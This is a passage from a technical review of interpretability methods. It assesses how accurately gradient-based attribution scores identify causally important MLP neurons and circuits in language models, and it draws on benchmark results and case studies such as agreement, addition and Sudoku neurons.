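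The simplest reliable way to get a short list of neurons is therefore to screen by gradient and verify by exact patching. The reliability score can be used to add candidates that the gradient ranked too low. The absolute size of the second-order term is better for finding these candidates than the ratio $\tilde R$, because the ratio can be large for a neuron whose first-order and second-order terms are both negligible.

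### Close agreement in one robot model and none in another

The reliability of gradients can vary a lot in some models outside language. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two systems that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The target was the error in the predicted movement, and the corrupted prompts altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right".

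In the model GR00T N1.7, gradient scores and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In the other model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the Pearson correlation was 0.089 and the rank correlation was 0.097, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The worst errors in $\pi_{0.5}$ came from reversed-direction prompts. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible. Leaving out these prompts raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so they do not explain the whole failure.

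The size of the components cannot explain the difference either, since both studies patched whole layers. The two models differ in how language reaches the movement module, among other things, and Wulff and Cangelosi did not isolate the cause. They also ran each model at the numerical precision in which its developers released it, so rounding of very small gradients is another possible cause. Their experiment shows that close agreement in one model does not guarantee close agreement in another with a similar purpose, so a researcher who moves to a new model needs to repeat the comparison. The experiment does not provide an estimate of the error for neurons.

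### Direct evidence about neurons and inference from other components

Good direct evidence supports using gradient scores for post-activation neurons in Pythia models. Kramár and colleagues show that the scores rank most of the important neurons near the top, and Zhang and Wang show that a typical score is within about 4 to 6 percent of the exact effect. For pre-activation neurons, the typical error is about a third. Using post-activations instead reduces this error.

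The evidence is weaker for the neurons that matter most. Kramár and colleagues studied the top neurons but reported only their ranks, and Zhang and Wang measured error sizes but reported only medians for neurons. Zhang and Wang's top-5 results for heads are a reason for caution. Later layers should respond more linearly to changes in a neuron than in a head, because a neuron has one activation rather than a vector and usually changes the residual stream less. But neurons with unusually large effects may also be those that push later components across a threshold, and the medians would not show this.

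Results for sparse autoencoder latents support the idea that small components are easier to estimate. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2's residual stream, and the correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. These latents resemble neurons in that each contributes a fixed vector multiplied by one number. A few latents with large effects can dominate such a correlation, so the estimates for the others could still have serious relative errors.

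Applying results from plain neurons to gated ones is also partly an inference. The published error rates of 4 to 6 percent come from models without gates, so they don't include any error from gate multiplications in later blocks.

All of the language-model comparisons that report errors also use a target computed from the model's output. A researcher looking for the neurons that write a representation would instead use a projection in the middle of the model, where the estimates should be more accurate than in these studies. Finding the neurons that read a representation usually requires a target at the output, so the published errors are more relevant to that search, especially in early layers.

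## Tests on whole sets of top-ranked neurons

Researchers usually want a set of neurons that together account for a behaviour, so many studies test the top-ranked neurons as a group. They take the $k$ highest-scoring neurons, ablate either everything else or the set itself, measure the target score $m$, and repeat for many values of $k$.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $C$ be the chosen set and $\bar{C}$ all the other units of the same kind. Write $m(C)$ for the average target score when only the units in $C$ keep their own activations, and $m(\bar{C})$ for the average when researchers ablate $C$ instead. The full model gives $m(M)$, and ablating every unit gives $m(\varnothing)$. Then

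$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness is 1 when the set alone reproduces the full model's score. Completeness is 0 when ablating the set lowers the score as much as ablating everything, so a low value is good despite the name. Suppose $m$ is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated (invented numbers). If $m$ is 3.65 with the set alone and 1.2 without the set, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2.

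Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some neurons work against the right answer, and ablating them raises $m$. Both measures also depend on the type of ablation. Mean ablation preserves information the prompts share, such as that a verb comes next. A set that is faithful under mean ablation therefore carries the information that varies between prompts, while the neurons frozen at their means may still supply the shared information.

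In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou ran an earlier test that only removed the top neurons. They compared eight neuron scores on factual sentences by zeroing the ten MLP neurons that each score ranked highest. The best score was the increase in the correct token's log-probability when they added the neuron's output to the residual stream and decoded the result directly. Zeroing its top ten neurons lowered the average probability of the correct token from 21.5 to 9.2 percent in Llama-7B and from 7.1 to 3.4 percent in GPT2-large. The length of a neuron's output vector worked poorly as a score, even when multiplied by the activation.

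This score finds only neurons that write directly towards the answer. To find earlier neurons that activate them, Yu and Ananiadou took inner products between the earlier neurons' outputs and the later neurons' input weights. Zeroing 1,000 of these earlier neurons cut the answer's probability by about 95 percent in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1 percent.

All eight scores needed only a forward pass, and the comparison left gradient scores to future work. The results also cannot show that the top neurons are sufficient for the answer. Zeroing a neuron that nearly every prediction depends on would lower the answer's probability too.

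### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora, Wu and colleagues measured both faithfulness and completeness for gradient-ranked MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four agreement tasks:

- a simple subject, as in "The parents" (are or is);
- a verb inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers" (like or likes);
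- a verb after a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like" (does or do);
- a verb after a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars" (have or has).

Each prompt had a partner in which the relevant noun had the opposite grammatical number. The target was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each task, the study averaged every unit's score over 300 prompt pairs, took the top $k$ units, and used mean ablation to test them on 40 other pairs.

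A unit here is one neuron at one token position, so a set of 200 units may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. The model has 32 MLP blocks with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons at every position. The ablation covers only the kind of unit being tested. When MLP neurons are tested, the attention heads keep running, so a faithful set of neurons is sufficient only together with all of the model's attention.

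The first comparison used IG with ten backward passes. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates with similar faithfulness and completeness. These coordinates are the entries of the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. A single neuron's output vector usually has nonzero entries in nearly all of them, so preserving one neuron's output can take thousands of coordinates. The study attributes the difference to the privileged basis that the nonlinearity creates.

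According to the study, earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoder latents used MLP output coordinates as the "neuron" baseline, which made neurons look much less efficient than they are.

The neurons in the sets also made sense for the task. In a 500-unit set for the prepositional-phrase task, the high-scoring neurons at the subject noun were mostly in middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last token before the verb, the top neurons were in late layers and tracked the verb's form.

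### How RelP changes the backward pass

The study then replaced IG with RelP, the variant of attribution patching that treats parts of the model as constants in the backward pass. RelP takes only one such pass.

| Operation | Forward pass | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Stream divided by its size | Hold the divisor constant |
| Swish, also called SiLU | $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$ | Hold the sigmoid constant |
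| Attention | Weighted sum of value vectors | Hold the weights constant |
| Gating | Product of two factors | Halve the gradient |

For GELU, the constant is the cumulative probability that multiplies $z$. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a network's output by dividing it into shares as it passes backwards through the layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted this technique to patching.

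These rules are exact when the source value is zero. If a GELU neuron's input falls from 2 to 0, its output falls by 1.95. RelP gives the same change, because it multiplies the constant at 2, which is 0.977, by the input change of −2. The ordinary gradient gives −2.17. The gating rule is also exact in the earlier example, where halving the gradient's prediction of −12 gives the true change of −6.

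The rules are less accurate for other patches. When the GELU input rises from −3 to 2, as in the earlier saturation example, the output rises by 1.96 but RelP predicts a rise of 0.007, so RelP does not solve saturation. If only one factor of the gated activation falls to zero, the true change is still −6, but the halved gradient gives −3. Holding the attention weights constant also means that a neuron gets no credit for changing which tokens a later head attends to.

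The halving rule also restores the summation property. With the sigmoid held constant, a gated block is a product of two linear functions of its input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. For a function $f$ of this kind, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2f(x).$$

Multiplying activations by ordinary gradients would therefore double a contribution at every gated block it passes through, so it would be counted eight times after three blocks. The proof uses the activations themselves, so when researchers instead use differences in activations between two prompts, the scores need not add up to the change in $m$.

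Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The study tested whole block outputs and residual streams, so these correlations are weak evidence of RelP's accuracy for single MLP neurons. For post-activations, RelP can change only the part of the estimate that passes through later components.

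### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder latents

With IG, sparse autoencoder latents still gave somewhat smaller sets than MLP neurons in Llama. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four agreement tasks. RelP also slightly improved the sets of latents from MLP outputs, but not those from the residual stream.

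The comparison favours the autoencoders in one respect. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the study treated the leftover error as a single unit and included it in a set if its score was high enough, even though this error is a whole vector that may carry a lot of information. Neurons have no such error because they are part of the original model.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got a very different number in Pythia-70M. On three similar agreement tasks, they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while about 100 latents explained most of it. They followed the set-up of the earlier work that treated output coordinates as neurons, so their units were probably not MLP neurons in the usual sense. The models and autoencoders also differ. In these tests, RelP was as faithful as ten-step IG for latents and more faithful for neurons.

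The Llama result also held in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where sets of MLP neurons were again far smaller than sets of output coordinates and were competitive with autoencoder latents. Widening the 2B model's autoencoders from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference.

Matched prompts are hard to write for many behaviours, so the Llama study also computed scores using zero as the baseline instead of a second prompt. The RelP score is then the activation times the modified derivative. MLP neurons still gave the smallest sets, and RelP still needed fewer of them than IG, whether the evaluation used mean or zero ablation.

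*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that a reasonably complete set, though small, still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Preserving more than 80 percent of the behaviour also took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

### Steering neurons in a two-step question

The same study examined one set of neurons by asking the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model can map Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. The attribution target was the sum of the five highest logits, and the study kept the 257 neurons whose RelP scores were at least 0.5 percent of that sum.

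From these, the researchers chose 23 neurons with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for the general concept of a state could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

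One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had a surprisingly large effect. The study multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. On most of them, at least one factor made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These interventions confirm that researchers can use gradient scores to find neurons with specific causal roles. They are weaker evidence about the ranking as a whole, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons by their descriptions and chose a separate factor for each group. The researchers also excluded by hand 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and that a matched prompt might have cancelled out.

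### A benchmark for heads and MLP blocks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, Mueller et al., 2025) applies set-level tests to models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track evaluates methods for finding a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The benchmark has a public test set for development and a private one for its leaderboard. Its circuits consist of attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the edges between them, so the original benchmark did not test individual MLP neurons.

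Its two measures summarise the faithfulness curve. If $F(p)$ is the faithfulness of the top proportion $p$ of components, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(p)\right|dp.$$

Higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) and lower CMD (circuit-model distance) are better. A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD.

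*Matryoshka attribution* describes two weaknesses of CPR. Faithfulness can rise far above 1, so a very high value at one circuit size can offset a low value at another. The area also comes mostly from large circuits, although researchers can study only small ones. Sizes up to 10 percent of the components make up only a tenth of the range. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include every component.

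RelP's results here are less impressive than its results on neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average CMD was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG along a path through the inputs and 0.74 for a random ranking. But plain attribution patching on edges, the method RelP modifies, also scored 0.08, so RelP had no clear advantage over it on this measure.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, designed GIM to estimate joint effects. Like RelP, it holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves gradients at products. Unlike RelP, it keeps the route through the attention weights and changes how the gradient passes through the softmax. If $g_j$ is the derivative of $m$ with respect to attention weight $s_j$, the derivative with respect to the corresponding attention score $a_j$ is

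$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\left(g_j - g_k\right).$$

Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.49 each and a third token 0.02, and the first two carry the same information. Then $g_1 = g_2$, so the first token's derivative is $g_1 - g_3$ multiplied by $s_1 s_3 = 0.0098$. The derivative is tiny because if the head attended less to the first token, it would attend more to the second. GIM recomputes the weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more equal. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and $s_1 s_3$ rises to 0.042, so the gradient stays larger for tokens that matter jointly.

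GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for IG along a path through the inputs. Some tests also included exact patching of each edge individually.

| Ranking method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| IG along a path through the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of single edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
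| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching measures each edge's own effect without approximation error, but IG and GIM both produced higher-scoring circuits than it did in the two Qwen tests. GIM did so even though it was inaccurate in most comparisons with single-head patching. Edin and colleagues deliberately assumed that a change would affect all interacting attention scores, which is wrong for a patch that changes only one.

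The CPR results may overstate GIM's advantage. On CMD, which penalises circuits that outperform the full model, GIM did about as well as IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at separating components that support the answer from those that oppose it. Removing the opposing components raises CPR, but the circuit then no longer behaves like the full model.

Ordinary IG follows a straight line between two inputs, and much of that line may lie in saturated regions, where the gradient is almost zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) instead builds the path step by step from the model's gradients to avoid these regions. It scores edges, so it doesn't test neurons directly.

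*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition built on the benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods. Filtering out components with unstable contributions also helped.

### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) learns the ranking by training on the set-level test itself. Every unit starts with a score of 0. At each training step, the method draws a random set size $k$ and a prompt pair, and gives each unit with score $s_i$ a weight

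$$\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c), \quad \text{with } c \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

A unit with weight 1 computes its activation normally, and a unit with weight 0 takes its value from the other prompt. Intermediate weights mix the two. The method then measures $m$, backpropagates to the scores and adjusts them to improve the result.

For example, three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Each weight grows with $k$, so larger sets contain the smaller ones and one ranking works for every set size.

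The method is closely related to gradient attribution. The gradient at the first training step is the activation difference times the derivative in the partly mixed model, and its average over set sizes is a weighted form of IG. Later steps differ from IG because they measure each unit's value given the other units' current scores, so two redundant units can receive different scores from those they would get if tested alone.

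On the private benchmark, *Matryoshka attribution* reports an average CPR score of 5.6 for edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Matching the full model at every circuit size would score 1. The training maximised the logit difference, and CPR rises with that difference without limit, so part of the lead comes from finding circuits that outperform the full model.

The study also extended the benchmark to individual MLP neurons and autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, treating each token position separately. It added a measure called compactness, which is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. The range from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the units therefore counts as much as the range from 50 to 100 percent.

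The learned scores had the highest CPR for every kind of unit. On compactness, they beat IG for some kinds and came close behind it for others, although they could beat IG when trained more often on small sets. IG is therefore still a strong method for finding small sets that preserve the right answer, and it takes far less computation than the 5,000 training steps used for the extended benchmark.

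### A good set with bad scores, and the reverse

A set can be excellent even if most of the individual scores are wrong, because faithfulness and completeness depend only on which neurons are in the set. If a method overestimates one neuron tenfold and underestimates another by half, but both stay in the top 200, the curves at $k = 200$ do not change. Adding an irrelevant neuron also leaves faithfulness unchanged and only makes the set slightly larger than necessary.

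These tests can also fail to detect missing neurons. If one neuron adds 1 to $m$ and another subtracts 1, a method that misses both may still find a set with perfect faithfulness and completeness. A researcher relying on that set would wrongly conclude that the first neuron doesn't matter.

The reverse problem appears when neurons are redundant. Adding a third neuron to the earlier example gives $m = \min(1, a+b) + 0.2c$. All three activations equal 1, and ablation sets them to 0. As before, exact patching of single neurons gives $a$ and $b$ scores of zero, while IG gives each a score of size 0.5. Both methods give $c$ a score of size 0.2, so exact patching ranks $c$ first and IG ranks it last.

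| Set | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ (top one by exact patching) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| $a$ | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| $a$ and $b$ (top two by IG) | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The exact ranking ranks single neurons correctly, but the neuron it puts first is the worst one to start a faithful set with. The set of $a$ and $c$ has perfect faithfulness but misses $b$, and only the completeness score shows this. Such redundancy plausibly explains why exact patching fell behind IG and GIM in the Qwen tests, though Edin and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

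Success with a whole set therefore justifies using a gradient ranking to narrow the search to a few hundred neurons, or to change a behaviour by intervening on them together. A claim about any particular neuron in the set still requires patching that neuron individually and, where redundancy is likely, testing it jointly with others.

The agreement tests also used output logits as the target, so their sets may include neurons that do not write a representation of grammatical number. To test a set of neurons that write a representation, a researcher can use the same formulas with the projection $u \cdot r$ as $m$. Faithfulness then measures how much of the representation remains when only the chosen neurons keep their own activations.

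## Case studies: neurons found for particular representations

The agreement and capital-city neurons in the previous section came from searches that started with a model's output. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (September 2026) instead located a representation first and then searched for the neurons that read it.

### Twelve neurons that compare two numbers

In prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents the size of each number along a single direction. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second number. The residual stream at that position then contains both sizes along two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.08), which span the plane that the study patched.

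Principal component analysis gave the direction for the second number. The direction for the first came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Trained directions can overfit. One trained on only 16 examples gave the intended answer on all of them but on only 69 percent of new ones, so the study used 128. DAS can also find a direction that changes the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, a risk noted in the study. In that case, a neuron could rank highly without playing any part in ordinary comparisons.

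The plane carried most of the relevant information. When the two runs differed in the first number, patching the plane gave the intended answer on 81 percent of 400 test examples, compared with 82.5 percent when patching the whole stream at the end of the layer. When they differed in the second number, the figures were 94.8 percent for the plane and 98.5 percent for the whole stream.

The study then froze whole blocks to find where the model used the plane, and narrowed the search to the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15. Attribution patching ranked the 37,888 neurons in these blocks twice, once for each number that could change. Twelve neurons, six in each block, were in the top 20 of both rankings. Two random lists of 20 would share about 0.01 neurons on average, so chance cannot explain the overlap. But the overlap does not show that the scores are accurate, because both rankings rely on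 the same linear approximation and could contain the same errors.

The test on separate examples is better evidence. Freezing the 12 neurons at their unpatched values significantly reduced the success of the plane patch, and the study compared this with random sets of 12 neurons. These 12 neurons therefore carry a substantial part of the patched information to the answer.

The study also recorded each neuron's activation over a grid of number pairs. In layer 14, some neurons, such as neuron 6150, respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others, such as neuron 9459, compare the numbers within such a range. Selected neurons in layer 15 have positive activations when the second number is larger and negative activations otherwise. They write to a single direction that encodes which number is larger. Patching this direction gave the intended answer on every test example when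 the first number changed, but on only 65.5 percent when the second number changed.

The study set one layer-14 neuron at a time to its value from the other run and measured how the layer-15 neurons responded. This tests the links between neurons but not any single neuron's effect on the answer. The study also makes no general claim that the model needs the components it found, since other routes might take over if someone removed them.

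### Emotion directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, searched for neurons that write representations of emotions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 480 short descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. At each layer, they took the activation for each reply and subtracted the average over the six replies to the same event, which removes what the event contributes. They then averaged the results over events to get one direction per emotion and layer. When they added these directions to layers 11 to 20 and left out the emotion instruction, 91 percent of replies to new events expressed the intended emotion, according to GPT-4o-mini.

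Their neuron ranking did not use backpropagation. If $v$ is the emotion direction just after a neuron's own MLP block, the neuron's score is

$$c_i = a_i\left(w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot v\right),$$

averaged over replies that expressed the emotion. However, gradient times activation would give the same number for the target $v \cdot r$, and in this setting the gradient is exact. The study therefore provides evidence about a gradient score but none about the linear approximation.

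The score uses no second prompt, so a neuron that adds the same amount along the anger direction in every reply would still rank as an anger neuron. The low overlap between the sets chosen for different emotions (0.056 on average) does not rule out such neurons. Wang and colleagues removed the average over emotions, so the six directions point partly away from one another. A neuron that constantly pushes towards anger therefore usually pushes away from some other emotions, and would be missing from the sets for those emotions.

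To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues zeroed the top $k$ neurons in every layer at once, at the last token of the prompt. On a separate set of events, they measured the projection onto the emotion direction, summed over all layers. In Llama, the projection fell sharply at two and four neurons per layer, then levelled off up to 128, the largest number tested. The model has 28 layers, so zeroing roughly 56 to 112 neurons in total caused most of the drop. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect, averaged over ten draws.

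They describe the results for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the same pattern, but the numbers differ in an important way.

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Anger | Happiness | Fear | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 | −153 | −71 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −171 | −260 | −131 | −0.4 |
| 32 | −498 | −474 | −387 | −3.1 |
| 128 | −657 | −636 | −549 | −9.8 |
| 512 | −837 | −796 | −740 | −41.7 |

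The effect per neuron shrinks quickly in Qwen, but the total effect keeps growing. Across the six emotions, the top four neurons per layer account for only 18 to 33 percent of the drop at 512. The claim that a few neurons dominate therefore fits Llama much better than Qwen.

Arithmetic also explains part of the drop. Zeroing a neuron removes exactly its contribution to the projection in its layer, so zeroing the largest positive contributors should lower the projection unless other components compensate. The separate events show that the same neurons contribute on new text, and the random draws show that most neurons contribute little. The test does not show that the reply becomes less emotional. Summing projections over layers also inflates the numbers, because a change in an early layer usually stays in the residual stream and counts again in every later layer.

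A second experiment addresses the problem of constant neurons. Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction and raised each top neuron's activation by the typical difference between its activation for the target emotion and its average across all six emotions. The emotion projection rose sharply even for small $k$. A neuron with the same activation for every emotion has a difference of zero, so the rise must have come from neurons whose activation varies with emotion.

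Applying such changes to neurons and attention heads together, about 560 components in all, produced the intended emotion in 99.65 percent of Llama's replies. In Qwen, changes twice as large succeeded in 66 percent of cases on average, ranging from 18 percent for anger to 100 percent for disgust. These results do not show how much of the effect came from the neurons and how much from the heads.

The random control supports the choice of neurons more than the choice of heads. In Qwen, zeroing one random attention head per layer lowered the projection by 129, while zeroing the top-ranked head in each layer lowered it by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion.

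### Addition on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adds two numbers below 100. It describes each number's representation as a generalised helix, with one straight axis for the number's size and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To check the description, they replaced the model's real activation with the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They propose that the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$ by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock.

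One study of addition in GPT-J ranked the model's neurons by attribution patching at the last token, kept the top 4,587 (about 1 percent), and replaced the others with their mean activations. The model still completed 80 percent of the prompts correctly. The patching experiments used only problems that the intact model solves, so the ablation apparently made it fail about one in five of them. The similar figure of 80.5 percent is the intact model's accuracy on all 10,000 addition problems.

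This tests whether the 4,587 neurons are sufficient. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not report the effect of removing them and keeping the rest, so the set may leave out redundant neurons. They also do not report results for a random 1 percent of neurons, which would be unlikely to do as well, or for a separate group of prompts. Without separate prompts, it is harder to judge whether the ranking fits some problems better than others.

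The size of the set also depends on the measure. Replacing some neurons with their means raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these ablations raise the logit a lot on a few prompts. For example, an ablation that raises the logit by 6 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on four others raises the average by 0.4, but could make the model answer those four incorrectly. They did not test this explanation. They used accuracy to choose the cut-off.

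The attribution target was the answer rather than the helix, so the ranking alone does not connect the neurons to the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark made that connection by plotting each neuron's pre-activation against $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The most common periods in $a+b$ were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same as in the helix. When they replaced the real pre-activations with fitted periodic curves, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance that the real values gave.

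They also used path patching, which changes only what a neuron sends straight to the logits, to measure the direct effect of each of the 4,587 neurons. About 700 neurons accounted for 80 percent of the set's direct effect, and 84 percent of those 700 came after layer 18. Together with the fitted curves, this suggests that the neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read $a$ and $b$ and help build the helix for the sum, while later neurons read that helix and write the answer.

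The path-patching results are exact evidence about individual late neurons. But a neuron in layer 14 that helps build the helix may have almost no direct effect, so its place in the ranking still depends on the gradient. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the two helices.

The 12 comparison neurons and the 4,587 addition neurons met different criteria, so the counts don't show that addition needs hundreds of times as many neurons. The comparison neurons were selected from two blocks for carrying one change forward. The addition neurons, in GPT-J, had to replace everything that varies in the MLP blocks at the last token, including the output for each possible sum.

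### Sudoku neurons found without gradients

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, in which each token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. Linear probes on its middle layers could identify the digits present in every row, column and box. When they patched the probe directions so that a digit appeared to be already in the target cell's row, column and box, the logit for placing that digit fell by up to 25.

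They then looked for neurons that detect a forced cell, meaning an empty cell with only one possible digit. For each pair of a neuron in the last MLP block and a cell, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. The gap was close to zero for nearly all pairs, but 91 neurons had a gap above 3.0. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

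This procedure finds neurons by what they respond to, without using gradients. It does not show whether the neurons influence the answer, so Kniazev and Fijalkow examined their output weights. On average, each neuron added 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits for its own cell, with very little difference between digits, and −0.02 to those for other empty cells. This calculation is close to exact for neurons in the last block.

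For the causal test, they collected 1,000 held-out board positions with two forced cells and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other forced cell rose by 0.66. (The drop of 11.4 is much larger than 3.00, probably because the weight calculation describes one unit of activation and these neurons are usually more active than that.)

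The second forced cell is an unusually good control because it is on the same board, in the same forward pass, and depends on the same kind of neuron, so general damage to the model would have affected it too. Most of the 1,000 ablations removed a single neuron, since most cells have only one detector. None of the gradient-based studies in this section tests single neurons' effects on the answer as directly.

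The search was easier than searches in language models because Kniazev and Fijalkow knew the rules of the game and could list the variables a neuron might detect. Few variables in ordinary text are so easy to list. The model also happened to use one or two neurons per cell.

A gradient search could also have missed these neurons. Before the last MLP block, the correct digit was already ahead of the other eight digits for its cell in 98.8 percent of forced cells. The detector therefore raises the logits of all nine digits to make the model fill that cell next, and does not help choose among them. If the target were the logit of the correct digit minus that of a wrong digit in the same cell, the two boosts would nearly cancel. Attribution patching would then score the neuron near zero, and exact patching would also miss it. A target that compares the correct placements in the two forced cells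 would give the neuron a high score.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The Sudoku test shows that a neuron affects one cell and not another. A dispute over how language models store facts centres on a similar question about specificity.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used IG to rank MLP neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution to the probability of the correct word in prompts that state a fact with the answer left out. They kept neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact and named them knowledge neurons. On average, setting these neurons' activations to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the activations made it more likely.

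These tests show that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they store the fact. Niu and colleagues made this objection in 2024. They found that the same editing methods could change how a model handles certain grammatical patterns, and that the theory did not adequately explain how models express facts. In their view, MLP weights may store complex patterns, but these patterns are not knowledge.

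In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that the IG ranking often selects routing neurons, which adjust the prediction in general ways, for example by making common words such as "the" and "in" more likely. He had already identified 27 neurons that he considers routing neurons among the 3,072 in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. When he applied Dai and colleagues' method to that block with 20 prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were among these 27, about 40 times as many as chance would produce. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Balogh argues that if they stored particular facts, the same neurons should not rank highly for prompts about both Paris and Jupiter.

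When he zeroed the top 20 neurons, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. Ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. He concludes that facts reach the last block through attention, and that IG finds neurons that influence the answer rather than neurons that store the fact.

The recurrence of the same neurons across facts is convincing evidence that this ranking is not a list of fact-specific neurons. It is also expected, because Dai and colleagues' method compares each neuron's activation with a baseline of zero instead of its activation on a matched prompt, and so also credits neurons that serve the same general function on every prompt. Requiring a neuron to recur across phrasings of one fact does not remove these neurons, because they recur across all facts.

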